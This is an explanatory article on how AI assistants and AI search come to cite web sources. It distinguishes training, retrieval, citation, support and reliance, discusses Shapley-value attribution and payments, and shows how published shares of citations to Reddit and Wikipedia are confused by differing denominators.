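# Measuring where AI answers get their information, and why the denominators mislead

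## How an AI answer comes to have sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in prose, and many of their answers include links to web pages. Google also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results, and offers a conversational version of its search engine, called AI Mode. According to Google's June 2026 post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode has over one billion.

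To find out where AI answers get their information, people count the links, read records of the searches an assistant ran, or try to trace an answer back to the text its developer trained the model on. Each method measures a different connection between an answer and a source, but people often report the results as if they all measured the same thing. The connections differ because of how an assistant builds an answer, a process that starts well before anyone asks a question.

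### Training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. During training, the model predicts each next word in a very large collection of text, the training corpus, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Much of the corpus usually comes from the web. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and graded answers to turn it into an assistant.

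By the end of training, the weights hold a good deal of the information in the corpus. A trained model can give a sensible answer about what a dandelion is with no document open. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for whatever a model can state from its weights without looking anything up. This knowledge comes with no record of its sources, because thousands of pages about dandelions each changed the same weights by a tiny amount, and ordinary training doesn't record which page made which change. If a user asks where the model learned a fact, the model generates that answer by next-word prediction too, and it may name a book that had nothing to do with the fact.

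### From a question to a set of links

A model on its own has no information about events after its developer stopped collecting text, so most assistants can also search. In this technique, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant text from outside the model and supplies it along with the question. Companies also call this grounding. Google's advice to website owners illustrates it with the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which can also be used to trace the whole process.

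The model's first output is either an answer or a short structured request that the surrounding software recognises as an instruction to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, lists what normally triggers a search: news, current prices, facts about people or organisations that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. Claude answers questions about established facts and basic science directly. The lawn question falls between these cases. Advice on weeds changes slowly, so an assistant might well answer from its weights, without using any retrieved page. A question about which weedkillers are on sale this spring will probably trigger a search.

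If there is a search, the model writes its own queries, called grounding queries. Google's systems send several at once. For the lawn question, Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns", a query about removing weeds without chemicals, and one about preventing weeds. The user never mentioned herbicides, but the model's wording gives their makers and reviewers a chance to appear in the answer.

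According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may also use a person's approximate location and saved memories when it rewrites a question. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, for example, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Two people who type the same lawn question in Arizona and in Scotland could therefore end up with different queries and different pages.

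The queries go to a search engine, which may belong to another company. OpenAI sends some of ChatGPT's queries to outside providers, and Microsoft's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* says that nearly every major assistant uses Microsoft's own grounding technology. The engine looks up the queries in its index, a processed copy of the web with pages split into short passages. Microsoft's *Evolving role of the index* warns that this processing can distort the substance of a page. The same post describes retrieval as a loop in which a system may look at the first results, refine its queries and search again. For example, a lawn search that returns mostly pages about dandelions might lead to a second search about when to spray them.

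The model may not receive everything the search engine returns. A model works only on the text in its context window, which holds the question, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions and whatever the search has added. With Anthropic's basic search tool, every result goes into that window. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run a small program to filter the results, and only what passes the filter is added. For example, a search might return twenty pages about weeds, and the model might receive passages from four of them.

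The model then writes its answer by next-word prediction, as before, with the passages in its context. It still relies mostly on its weights. Several of the passages may advise mowing high so that the grass shades out the weeds, but the model could probably have given that advice without any of them. Microsoft acknowledges in its post on the index that several sources can be merged into a single statement.

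The last step is to add displayed citations, the links or named sources that the user sees with the answer. Each citation is a small data record. In Google's developer interface for Gemini, the record gives a web address and the start and end positions of the text it is attached to in the answer. Claude's citations also include an excerpt from the cited page. Neither record includes a measure of whether the page changed the answer. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026), an audit of 167,551 citation entries, notes that a system can retrieve pages it does not cite, generate material from its parameters, or attach citations after it has selected an answer.

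### Who can see which sources

The set of sources changes from stage to stage, and so does who can observe it. "Outside auditor" here means a researcher or firm with no more access than the company sells to any developer.

| Stage | Sources involved | User | Outside auditor | Publisher | Company running the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Every document in the corpus | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company discloses the corpus | Crawler visits to its own site | The corpus |
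| Writing the queries | None yet, apart from the weights | Sometimes the queries | Often the queries | A sample of queries, or broad themes | The queries |
| Searching | Pages the engine returns | Little | Varies by company | Live visits to its own pages, if any | The results it receives; a search partner may hold the rest |
| Writing the answer | Passages in the context window, plus the weights | The finished text | The finished text | Nothing | The passages and the text |
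| Attaching links | Cited pages | The links | The links | Totals for its own site | The links |

Auditors can see more of the search results behind some AI answers than others. Google's interface returns the queries that Gemini ran and the citations in its answer, but not a list of the other pages the search found. Anthropic's normally returns the title and address of each search result, though the page text is encrypted. An auditor can therefore list the pages that Claude's search found but Claude did not cite, which is not possible for Gemini. In ChatGPT, the Sources button opens a panel that mixes cited sources with other relevant links, so counting every link in the panel as a citation gives too high a total.

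Publishers get summary data on how AI answers use their pages. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes a report that shows site owners their total citations, the pages that earned them and a sample of the grounding queries. It cautions that the page averages do not indicate what role a page played in any one answer. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, Google added clicks from its AI features to Search Console, its equivalent tool, and grouped the searches behind them into themes. Unlike Microsoft, Google withholds individual queries on privacy grounds, because so many of them are unique.

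A publisher can also check its own server logs, but they provide limited evidence about training. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for text that may be used in training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results. A third, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when they are needed to answer a user's question. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. The publisher can then tell from the log that a crawler visited, but not whether the text went into a training corpus, a search index or both.

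The company has by far the fullest record. Its logs can list every passage that entered the context window, but they don't show whether a passage affected the answer. To find that out, its engineers would have to remove the passage and run the question again.

### Five relations between an answer and a source

Suppose a university's gardening service has a page about dandelions, and an AI assistant answers a question about a lawn. The page can be related to the answer in five ways. It was *trained on* if the developer's corpus contained it. It was *retrieved* if a search returned it while the assistant was answering. It was *cited* if the user saw its name or a link to it. It is *supporting* if it backs the claim in the answer. It was *relied upon* if the answer would have been different without it.

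Training, retrieval and citation are events, so a record of each can exist, even if only the company holds it. Anyone who has both the answer and the page can check support by comparing them. Reliance is harder to check because it depends on what the assistant would have written without the page.

A page can be cited, support the answer, and be relied on in almost any combination. The assistant may cite the dandelion page for mowing advice it would have given anyway, so the page is cited and supports the answer, but the assistant didn't rely on it. Or the assistant may retrieve a page reporting that a country has banned a certain weedkiller, and drop that product from its suggestions without citing the page. The answer then relied on a page that a count of links would miss. A gardening manual that exists only on paper could support every sentence of the answer even though no part of the system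 ever accessed it. A cited page may also fail to support the claim beside it, and OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to open the source and check.

Press coverage tends to conflate training on a source, citing it and relying on it. Semafor's *Chatbots are learning from Reddit and LinkedIn* (2026) reported on a study by Semrush, an AI marketing company, of how often chatbots cite various websites. "Learning from" suggests training. The article also tells marketers that social media posts are "directly influencing" how a brand appears in AI results, which is a claim about reliance. A count of citations can't establish that chatbots were trained on a site or that their answers rely on it.

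The article also says the top models are "mostly citing" the two sites, but "mostly" doesn't specify what Semrush divided by. A percentage is the number of things of interest (the numerator) divided by the number of things in the larger set they come from (the denominator). Suppose twenty answers about lawns display 100 links in total, and ten of those links, spread over eight answers, go to a gardening site. The site then has 10% of the links and appears in 40% of the answers. Companies use both measures. Microsoft's *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools* gives site owners their share of the links for each grounding query, while Google's "impression share" is a share of answers.

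### Who wants the measurement

Publishers want to be paid for their articles, and they can bargain better if they can show that an assistant depends on those articles. They also need a way to withhold them. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers control the use of their search content in generative AI. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also obliges Google to explain how it uses that content and to report how users engage with it. The CMA expects this to improve publishers' position when they negotiate content deals. Google had until December 3, 2026 to comply, with three more months for controls over single pages, according to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

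Publishers can set separate controls for training and retrieval. A publisher that blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot has told OpenAI not to train on its pages, while leaving them open to retrieval and citation. What that publisher can fairly charge for is a separate question, because a link shows that the user saw its name but is weak evidence of how much worse the answer would have been without its reporting.

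Regulators have their own interest in attribution, which the CMA presents as a matter of consumer trust. Companies that watch their reputation want to know which pages shape what an assistant tells customers about them, so they can correct those pages or publish better ones. They can reasonably start with a list of cited sites, though they may end up editing a page that had no effect on the answer.

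Misinformation researchers need to know how a false claim reached an answer because the remedy depends on it. A search engine can demote a retrieved page, but if the claim came from the model's weights, taking the page off the web does not change them.

Investors care where AI answers get their information because some publishers and online forums now earn money by licensing their text to AI companies. An assistant may link to a forum often even if it could give much the same answers from other pages or from its weights. In that case, the number of links is a poor guide to how much the forum's next licence will earn.

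## What it means for an answer to rely on a source

An answer relies on a source if the answer would have been different without it. Many philosophers define causes this way, using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under other conditions. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best known, described a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). For an AI answer, the test compares the answer with the source available to the answer with it removed, while the question, model, instructions and other sources stay the same.

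In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) propose a test that compares the meaning of answers rather than their wording. A source contributed to an answer if the model's answer without it would no longer imply the original one. In their example, someone asks for the diameter of the moon and the assistant answers "3,475 kilometers". If the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers" without the source, the source mattered. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the source made no difference, because that is the same length in other units. They wrote the test for training documents, but it works just as well for a page returned by a search.

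An assistant also picks its words partly at random, so two runs of one question can differ even with the same sources. Lewis later extended the theory to chancy events, in which an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without that cause. Suppose an auditor asks for lawn advice 100 times with the page about a country banning a certain weedkiller available, and 100 times with it removed. The assistant leaves the weedkiller out of 90 answers with the page and 15 without it, so the page raised the chance of omission by 75 percentage points. The auditor still can't be certain that any single answer depended on the page, since some would have left the weedkiller out anyway.

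To compare whole answers, the auditor can use a standard measure called total variation distance:

R = max |P(E) − Q(E)|

Here P is the distribution of answers with the source, Q is the distribution without it, and E is any group of answers, such as all those that leave out the weedkiller. R is the largest gap between a group's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is 0 if the source makes no difference and 1 if the two conditions never produce the same answer.

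The result also depends on where the auditor removes the source. Deleting a passage from the context window leaves the other passages in place. Deleting the page from the search index is a bigger change, because the engine will probably return another page instead, perhaps with the same advice. A developer could also retrain the model without the page in its training corpus. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of retraining the gold-standard definition of a training example's influence. An answer might change under one of these removals and not under the others, so anyone who claims that an answer relies on a source should specify which removal they mean.

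### Support, exposure and origin

Any astronomy textbook with the right figure supports the answer "3,475 kilometers", and as Worledge and colleagues point out, it would support the same output from any other model. Reliance, however, can vary from model to model. A large model may have the figure in its weights, while a small one may get it wrong unless a search returns it.

Exposure means the system read the source, in training or while answering, whether or not the source changed the answer. Origin is where the information first appeared. A newspaper can be the origin of a story in an AI answer even if the system never had access to the newspaper.

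These relations differ when an assistant looks up something the model already knew. Suppose it searches for the moon's diameter and copies the figure from an astronomy page. If the page had been missing, the model would have given the same figure from its weights. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and their usual example has two assassins taking aim at a dictator. One fires, so the other holds back. The shot kills the dictator, but without it the other assassin would have killed him. Lewis handled the case by tracing a chain in which the death depended on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depended on the assassin taking aim. A similar chain may run from the astronomy page to the copied figure, so in one sense the page produced the answer. The answer still did not rely on the page, because the user would have got the same fact either way. An engineer tracing an error may want the chain,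 but a company can't use it to work out how much worse its assistant would be without the page.

Pre-emption is probably common. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models, collected in March and April 2025. Of these, 34% of answers from Google's Gemini models and 24% from OpenAI's GPT-4o models had no logged page visits, though the logs may be missing some visits. If models can answer that many questions without searching, they probably also know some of the facts they do look up.

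### Copies and originals

News articles often appear on several sites because publishers let other outlets republish them, a practice called syndication. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how eight AI search tools deal with this. Its researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

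Some of the errors involved citing copies instead of the originals. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of Tribune articles for three of the ten excerpts. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. DeepSeek attributed excerpts to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use an assistant to identify excerpts, so these rates may not hold for ordinary questions or for newer models.

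When ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News copy, it might have been unable to identify the article without that copy or another version within reach. In that case, the answer relied on the copy. The answer also depended on USA Today's reporting, because Yahoo News would have had nothing to copy if USA Today had never published the article, yet a citation count includes only Yahoo News. The answer can rely on both sources because we are considering two different alternatives, one without the copy and one without the original article.

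An encyclopedia article that summarises a newspaper report is a similar case, except that the wording is new, so a search for matching text may not lead back to the newspaper. Suppose an assistant answers from the encyclopedia. Deleting the newspaper's web page today would not change the answer, because the encyclopedia article already exists, so the answer does not rely on that page. It did depend on the newspaper's reporting, because if the newspaper had never run the story, the encyclopedia's editors would have had nothing to summarise, unless another paper had covered it. Lewis's rule gives different results for these two changes because it holds the past fixed up to the moment of each change.

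### Two copies, with numbers

Suppose the assistant retrieves two copies of the same article, A and B, and the model can't supply the article's news from its weights. The answer scores 1 if it contains the news and 0 if it doesn't. One copy is enough, so the answer scores 1 with A, with B or with both.

The leave-one-out effect of A is the value with both copies minus the value with B alone, or 1 − 1 = 0. B also scores 0, yet removing both copies lowers the value from 1 to 0. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, add a useless third document, C, which also scores 0. Anyone using these scores to decide which documents to drop would drop all three and lose the news. Such overlap is normal in search. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat documents retrieved for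 one query as independent, because their content tends to overlap.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published another way of dividing the value of joint work. His method adds the sources one at a time, in random order, and credits each with the value it adds. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. A adds 1 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after. The two orders are equally likely, so A scores one half, and so does B. C never adds anything, so it scores 0.

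The general formula for source i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ t! (n − t − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every group T of sources that leaves out i, including the empty group. There are n sources, t of them in the group, and v(T) is the value of the answer when the model has only the sources in T. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the sources in T arrive before i, and the second is the value i then adds. With just the two copies, the empty group contributes ½ × (1 − 0) and the group containing B contributes ½ × (1 − 1), so A's score is ½.

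Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) applies to AI search. The scores add up to the total value. Sources that always add the same amount get the same score. A source that never adds anything gets zero. If the value is the sum of two parts, a source's score is the sum of its scores for each part. The drawback is that the assistant has to write a new answer for every combination of sources, and eight sources have 255 combinations, not counting the empty one.

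### Why reliance scores need not add up to 100%

Epidemiologists ran into the same problem when they tried to divide diseases among their causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate it with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. There would be 3 if they drank but didn't smoke, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. There would be 4 if they smoked but didn't drink, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases need both causes and count towards each.

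An AI answer can need two sources in the same way. Suppose one page gives a weedkiller's active ingredient and another reports that a country has banned that ingredient. An assistant needs both pages to work out that the product is illegal there, and could not reach that conclusion if either were removed. Here are the scores for that case, for the two copies, and for two pages that each supply a separate half of an answer.

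| Pages A and B | Leave-one-out, A and B | Total | Shapley, A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of each other | 0 and 0 | 0% | ½ and ½ | 100% |
| Both necessary | 1 and 1 | 200% | ½ and ½ | 100% |
| Separate halves | ½ and ½ | 100% | ½ and ½ | 100% |

Leave-one-out effects add up to 100% only when the pages contribute independently. Shapley values always add up to 100%, but they are identical in all three rows. An auditor who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether removing page A would change none of the answer, half of it or all of it.

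One cancer can have several causes, so the shares of cancer due to each cause can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland also describe critics who overlooked this when disputing an estimate that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. The critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that far less than 40% was left for work. An AI answer can likewise rely on several sources, so showing that 70% of answers rely on encyclopedias would not limit reliance on news sites to 30%.

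Some effects can't be divided among their causes. Rothman and Greenland's example is yellow shanks, a trait that some fowl develop only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in one strain and attribute it to genes. A farmer who has only that strain, and feeds some birds white corn, will attribute it to diet. Audits of AI systems have the same weakness, because differences between answers will seem to come from the pages if the auditor varies the pages and keeps one model, and from the models if the auditor gives the same pages to several models.

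### From "40% of answers" to "40% of the information"

Suppose a marketing firm finds that 40% of AI answers cite a certain site and concludes that 40% of the information in AI answers comes from it. Even with a fair sample of answers, that conclusion depends on six more premises.

1. *The assistant read the pages it cited.* Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in its search logs, either because the logs were incomplete or because the model produced the links from its weights. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

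2. *The cited pages support the answers.* This fails when an assistant credits the wrong article, as DeepSeek did for more than half of its excerpts.

3. *Without the site, the answers would have lacked the information.* This fails if another copy was available or the model already knew the fact.

4. *The information began with the site.* The firm needs this premise only if "comes from" refers to origin. It fails for syndicated copies and for encyclopedia articles that summarise newspapers.

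5. *An answer that cites the site got all its information there.* If every answer makes ten claims and the site backs one claim in each answer that cites it, then 40% of answers is only 4% of claims.

6. *Answers that don't cite the site took nothing from it.* This fails for pages that shape an answer without being cited, like the one about the weedkiller ban, and for anything the model learned from the site in training. Strauss and colleagues found that Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers, and that Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages per answer and cited a median of five.

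The firm's 40% figure may be too high if any of the first five premises fails and too low if the sixth fails, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the site contributed. More data on citations would not solve this. Where sources overlap or depend on each other, there may be no single correct share.

### Dividing the money

A publisher could reply that it only wants a fair way to divide money. Business partners often split profits that neither could have earned alone, and nobody expects the split to show how much of the profit each partner caused. On this view, the Shapley value is a convention, to be judged by whether its conditions are fair and what behaviour it encourages.

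This is a reasonable reply, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan show how such payments could work. The company divides a fraction of the revenue from each question among the sources in proportion to their Shapley values. If a question earns two cents and the company shares half, the owners of two identical articles get half a cent each. ProRata.AI, an AI search company, already shares half its revenue with its sources, though its scoring method is proprietary.

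Simpler rules give quite different payments. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested two of them on AI summaries of Amazon reviews, using 48 queries with eight reviews each. Splitting the money equally gave payments that differed from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and splitting it by each review's relevance to the query gave payments that differed by more than 30%. These differences are errors only if one accepts Shapley's conditions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge other ideas of fairness, including ones that consider what the content cost to produce, which a newspaper that spent months on an investigation might prefer.

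Versions of the Shapley value that need less computation can also measure something other than reliance. In Patel and colleagues' method, a language model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, and the sources then share the credit. If one source scores 0.6 on a point and another scores 1.0, they split the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the other 0.4, so they receive 0.3 and 0.7. On one set of test questions, the method agreed closely with human judgments of which sources were relevant, and it used 5.4% of the text that the full calculation needed. It also avoids having a model grade many rewritten answers. In one case, that grading gave two answers with the same meaning average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. But the method never removes a source and runs the question again, so it measures support and can give a page full credit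 for a fact the model could have stated without it.

Copying is a bigger problem, because owners can raise their total Shapley payment by listing copies of their data. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that Shapley payments discourage duplicates, but their reason, that each copy earns less as copies multiply, doesn't apply to the owner's total. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data and get half the money each. If one lists a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third. As the seller adds more copies, the share approaches the whole payment. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves a general version of this result and finds that leave-one-out payments don't reward copying. However, leave-one-out would pay both original sellers nothing.

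No formula can solve this if it pays out all the money and treats identical documents alike, because it must give three identical documents a third each, whoever owns them. If an assistant retrieves a Texas Tribune article along with copies on two other sites, the Tribune gets a third of the payment for its own reporting. To prevent that, the company would have to find out who owns each copy and which one came first. Patel and colleagues suggest grouping copies before rewarding sources that confirm each other, since a second source adds confidence only if it is independent.

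Even a fair division of money does not reliably predict what would happen if a source withdrew. With two copies of an article, each owner gets half the payment, yet either could withdraw its copy without changing the answer. Neither owner has much bargaining power alone, although the assistant would lose access to the news if both withdrew. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* raises a similar objection to the Global Burden of Disease study, which assigns each unit of lost health to a single cause. Removing a cause would rarely reduce the loss by exactly the amount assigned to it, because causes are often linked.

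## Citation percentages and what they divide by

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 100 questions about gardening. Forty of the answers have no links. The other 60 contain 300 links, and 45 of these, spread over 30 answers, go to one seed company's site. The ten most-cited sites, including the seed company's, receive 120 of the links. The auditor could correctly report that the company's site receives 15% of all links or 37.5% of links to the ten most-cited sites, or that it is cited in 30% of all answers or 50% of answers with links.

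| The company's total | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 citations | All 300 citations | 15% |
| 30 answers | All 100 answers | 30% |
| 30 answers | The 60 answers with links | 50% |
| 45 citations | The top ten sites' 120 citations | 37.5% |

The 15% is the company's citation share. Every citation goes to exactly one site, so citation shares add up to 100%, and one site's share can rise just because another's falls. If the assistant stopped citing the seed company and changed nothing else, total citations would drop from 300 to 255, and the share of a site with 30 citations would rise from 10% to 11.8%.

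The 30% is the company's answer share. An answer that cites five sites counts towards all five, so answer shares can add up to far more than 100%.

Whether to report 30% or 50% depends on whether answers without links belong in the sample. They do if the question is how often users see the company's name. Promptwatch, which tracks AI answers for brands, leaves out ChatGPT answers written without a web search, according to its *Top ChatGPT Citations by Domain*. That can be a large omission. MediaPost's *Search Fills the Gaps for AI Chat* reports Semrush's finding that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled has varied between 15% and 66.3%. If answers follow the same pattern, a site cited in 10% of searched answers could be cited in 1.5% to 6.6% of all answers.

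The 37.5% is the hardest to interpret, because its denominator depends on how many links the other nine sites get. If one of them lost 20 links to small sites outside the top ten, the seed company's share would rise to 45%, even though it still had 45 of the 300 links.

### Checking one percentage against another

When two published figures for a site disagree, some arithmetic can show whether their denominators could be the whole reason. Every answer that cites a site contains at least one link to it, so a site can't appear in more answers than it has citations. Dividing both numbers by the total number of answers gives:

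answers citing the site / all answers ≤ citations to the site / all answers

The right-hand side is the site's citation share multiplied by the mean number of citations per answer, so:

answer share ≤ citation share × mean citations per answer

The gardening sample has three citations per answer, which caps the seed company's answer share at 15% × 3 = 45%. The actual share is 45% ÷ 1.5 = 30%, because the answers that cite the company link to it 1.5 times on average. For the 60 answers with links, which have five citations each, the cap is 15% × 5 = 75% and the actual share is 75% ÷ 1.5 = 50%.

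If two published figures don't fit this rule, they must come from different answers or different ways of counting citations. If they do fit, they could both be right, but aren't necessarily.

A site's share of citations can be much smaller than the share of answers that cite it. cloro, a company that sells data on AI answers, reports both figures for the same set of ChatGPT answers in *Reddit AI Citations Are Declining*. In the days before August 8, 2026, answers with sources had an average of 13.2 each, and 3.28% of those sources were from Reddit. That is an average of 0.43 Reddit sources per answer, so at most 43% of the answers could have cited Reddit, and 26.7% did. Mistaking the citation share for the answer share would understate Reddit's presence by a factor of about eight.

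Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Backing Away From Reddit as Reddit Tries to Become OpenAI?* made that mistake when it described Promptwatch's figures for Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations as shares of "all outputs" and "all responses".

Vendors also confuse the share of responses that cite a source with the share of citations that go to it. Robinson (2026), in *Perplexity Loves Reddit*, uses data from the marketing company Evertune to report that Perplexity at times cited Reddit in 20% or more of its responses, but a heading in the article describes this as one in five of its citations. Both can be true only if answers that cite Reddit have, on average, as many Reddit links as the average answer has links of any kind. If the average answer had five links, answers that cite Reddit would need to average five Reddit links each, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

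### Profound and Semrush in 2025

Profound (2025), another company that tracks AI answers, analysed 680 million citations from August 2024 to June 2025. One of its tables gives Wikipedia 7.8% of all ChatGPT citations. Another gives Wikipedia 47.9% of the citations that went to the top ten sites, which together received only about 16% of ChatGPT's citations. Profound labels both tables correctly, but a reader who sees only the second could easily conclude that nearly half of ChatGPT's citations go to Wikipedia.

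A widely shared chart from June 2025 has a more serious labelling problem. Semrush collected 150,000 citations for 5,000 search keywords from ChatGPT, Perplexity and two Google products. The Indonesian data site Databoks, relying on a version by the statistics company Statista, reported that Reddit accounted for 40.1% of total citations, followed by Wikipedia at 26.3%, YouTube at 23.5%, Google at 23.3% and Yelp at 21%. These five figures add up to 134%, and all ten in the chart add up to 208%, so they can't be shares of total citations.

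The chart's percentages are probably shares of answers. If each keyword produced one answer from each of the four systems, the answers averaged 7.5 citations each. Reddit could then have appeared in 40.1% of the answers with as little as 5.3% of the citations. Its actual share of citations could have been higher, but the chart doesn't show that it was close to 40%.

Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) later reported that ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of its responses in early August 2025. Profound's table gives Reddit 1.8% of ChatGPT's citations. For both to describe the same answers, ChatGPT would have had to average at least 33 citations per answer. Semrush analysed just over 100 million citations from 230,000 prompts, which it checked weekly for 13 weeks on three systems. If every prompt ran on every system each week, that comes to about 11 citations per answer. ChatGPT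 may have been above that average, but it is hard to believe it was three times as high, so the different denominators can't account for the gap.

The dates explain some of the difference, since Profound's table stops in June. MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month* reports that by August, Profound put Reddit at more than 10% of ChatGPT's citations. Reddit could have that share of citations and appear in 60% of answers if each answer had six or more citations.

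However, Promptwatch used the same unit as Semrush and got a much lower result. Its average for August was 9.7% of ChatGPT responses, according to Barchart's *ChatGPT Could Kill the Reddit Star*. Promptwatch excludes answers without a search, which should raise its figure. The two companies probably asked ChatGPT very different questions.

### Three figures for Wikipedia in 2026

Even vendors who say they divide by all of ChatGPT's citations disagree about Wikipedia's share. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* reports 13.15% in the United States in January and February 2026. Robinson found that the share peaked at around 5% in five months of Evertune's data ending in February. Promptwatch puts it at 3–5%.

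The check can't settle this, because all three are supposed to be citation shares. The companies track different prompts, and they may not count links the same way. Similarweb counts a "citation event" each time ChatGPT references a domain in a response, so it's unclear whether three links to Wikipedia in one answer count once or three times.

The size of Similarweb's sample is also unclear. The article describes nearly 600,000 citation events across ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode combined. But its ChatGPT table lists 118,285 citations to Wikipedia as 13.15% of the total, which implies about 900,000 citations for ChatGPT alone. The AI Mode table implies another 590,000. Dividing Wikipedia's ChatGPT count by the figure in the text would give about 20% instead of 13.15%.

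On Promptwatch's page, one chart gives Reddit's 2–4% as a share of responses and another gives Wikipedia's 3–5% as a share of citations, so a reader can't use the page to compare the two sites.

### When the share falls but the count doesn't

Suppose the auditor repeats the gardening questions a month later. The seed company again gets 45 links in 30 answers, but the assistant now gives 450 links in total instead of 300. The company's citation share falls from 15% to 10%, although users are just as likely to see its name.

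Assistants do change how many links they show. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* reports that the average number of sources in a ChatGPT response fell noticeably around March 4, 2026, when OpenAI released a new model. cloro found that Google's AI Mode cut the sources in a cited answer from about 14 to about 5 in the week of August 24. Reddit's answer share in AI Mode fell from 16.6% in early August to 6.1% in early October, almost exactly the drop to expect if every site had lost links in proportion and Reddit had kept the same citation share. An analyst who followed only answer shares might conclude that Google had singled out Reddit.

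### The drop of September 2025

In September 2025, several trackers recorded a steep fall in ChatGPT's citations to Reddit. Semrush reported a drop from close to 60% of responses in early August to around 10% by mid-September. NP Digital's *Reddit's AI Visibility Drop-Off* (2025), based on 75,000 prompts, reported a drop from about 8% in early September to under 2% after September 15.

Investors reacted about two weeks later, when the press covered Promptwatch's data. On October 1, Khan (2025) reported in *Reddit stock is tumbling and ChatGPT may be to blame* that Reddit had appeared in 2% of ChatGPT responses the day before, down from over 14% at its September peak. Reddit's shares fell more than 10% on October 1 and closed at $205.50 on October 2, down 14.4% from September 26. According to Barchart, investors cared partly because Reddit was reportedly exploring licensing deals that would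 pay more when AI answers cited it more often. Reddit also faced worries about slowing user growth, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*.

Profound's figures put Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations above 10% in the summer and at 1.2% between mid-September and mid-October, a fall of close to 90% from August. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) left out the summer and compared the 1.2% with 1.8% in June, which made the drop look slight and the panic seem unnecessary.

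The most popular explanation was that ChatGPT cited Reddit less because a change at Google had removed most Reddit pages from its search data. Until about September 10, anyone could add the setting "num=100" to a Google search and get 100 results on one page instead of ten. Data companies used it to copy Google's results in bulk, and OpenAI reportedly bought search data from some of them. G2's *Decoding Google's Role in Reddit's Recent ChatGPT Citation Dip* (2025) argues that when Google removed the setting, these companies could see only the top 10 or 20 results. It cites an estimate by the search analytics company Ahrefs that Reddit falls outside the top 20 for 57.8% of the keywords it ranks for.

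Sergei Rogulin of Semrush doubts that this was the main cause. In Semrush's data, only 34% of Reddit's rankings were between positions 21 and 100, too few to explain such a large fall. He suspects that OpenAI deliberately reduced its dependence on a few sites.

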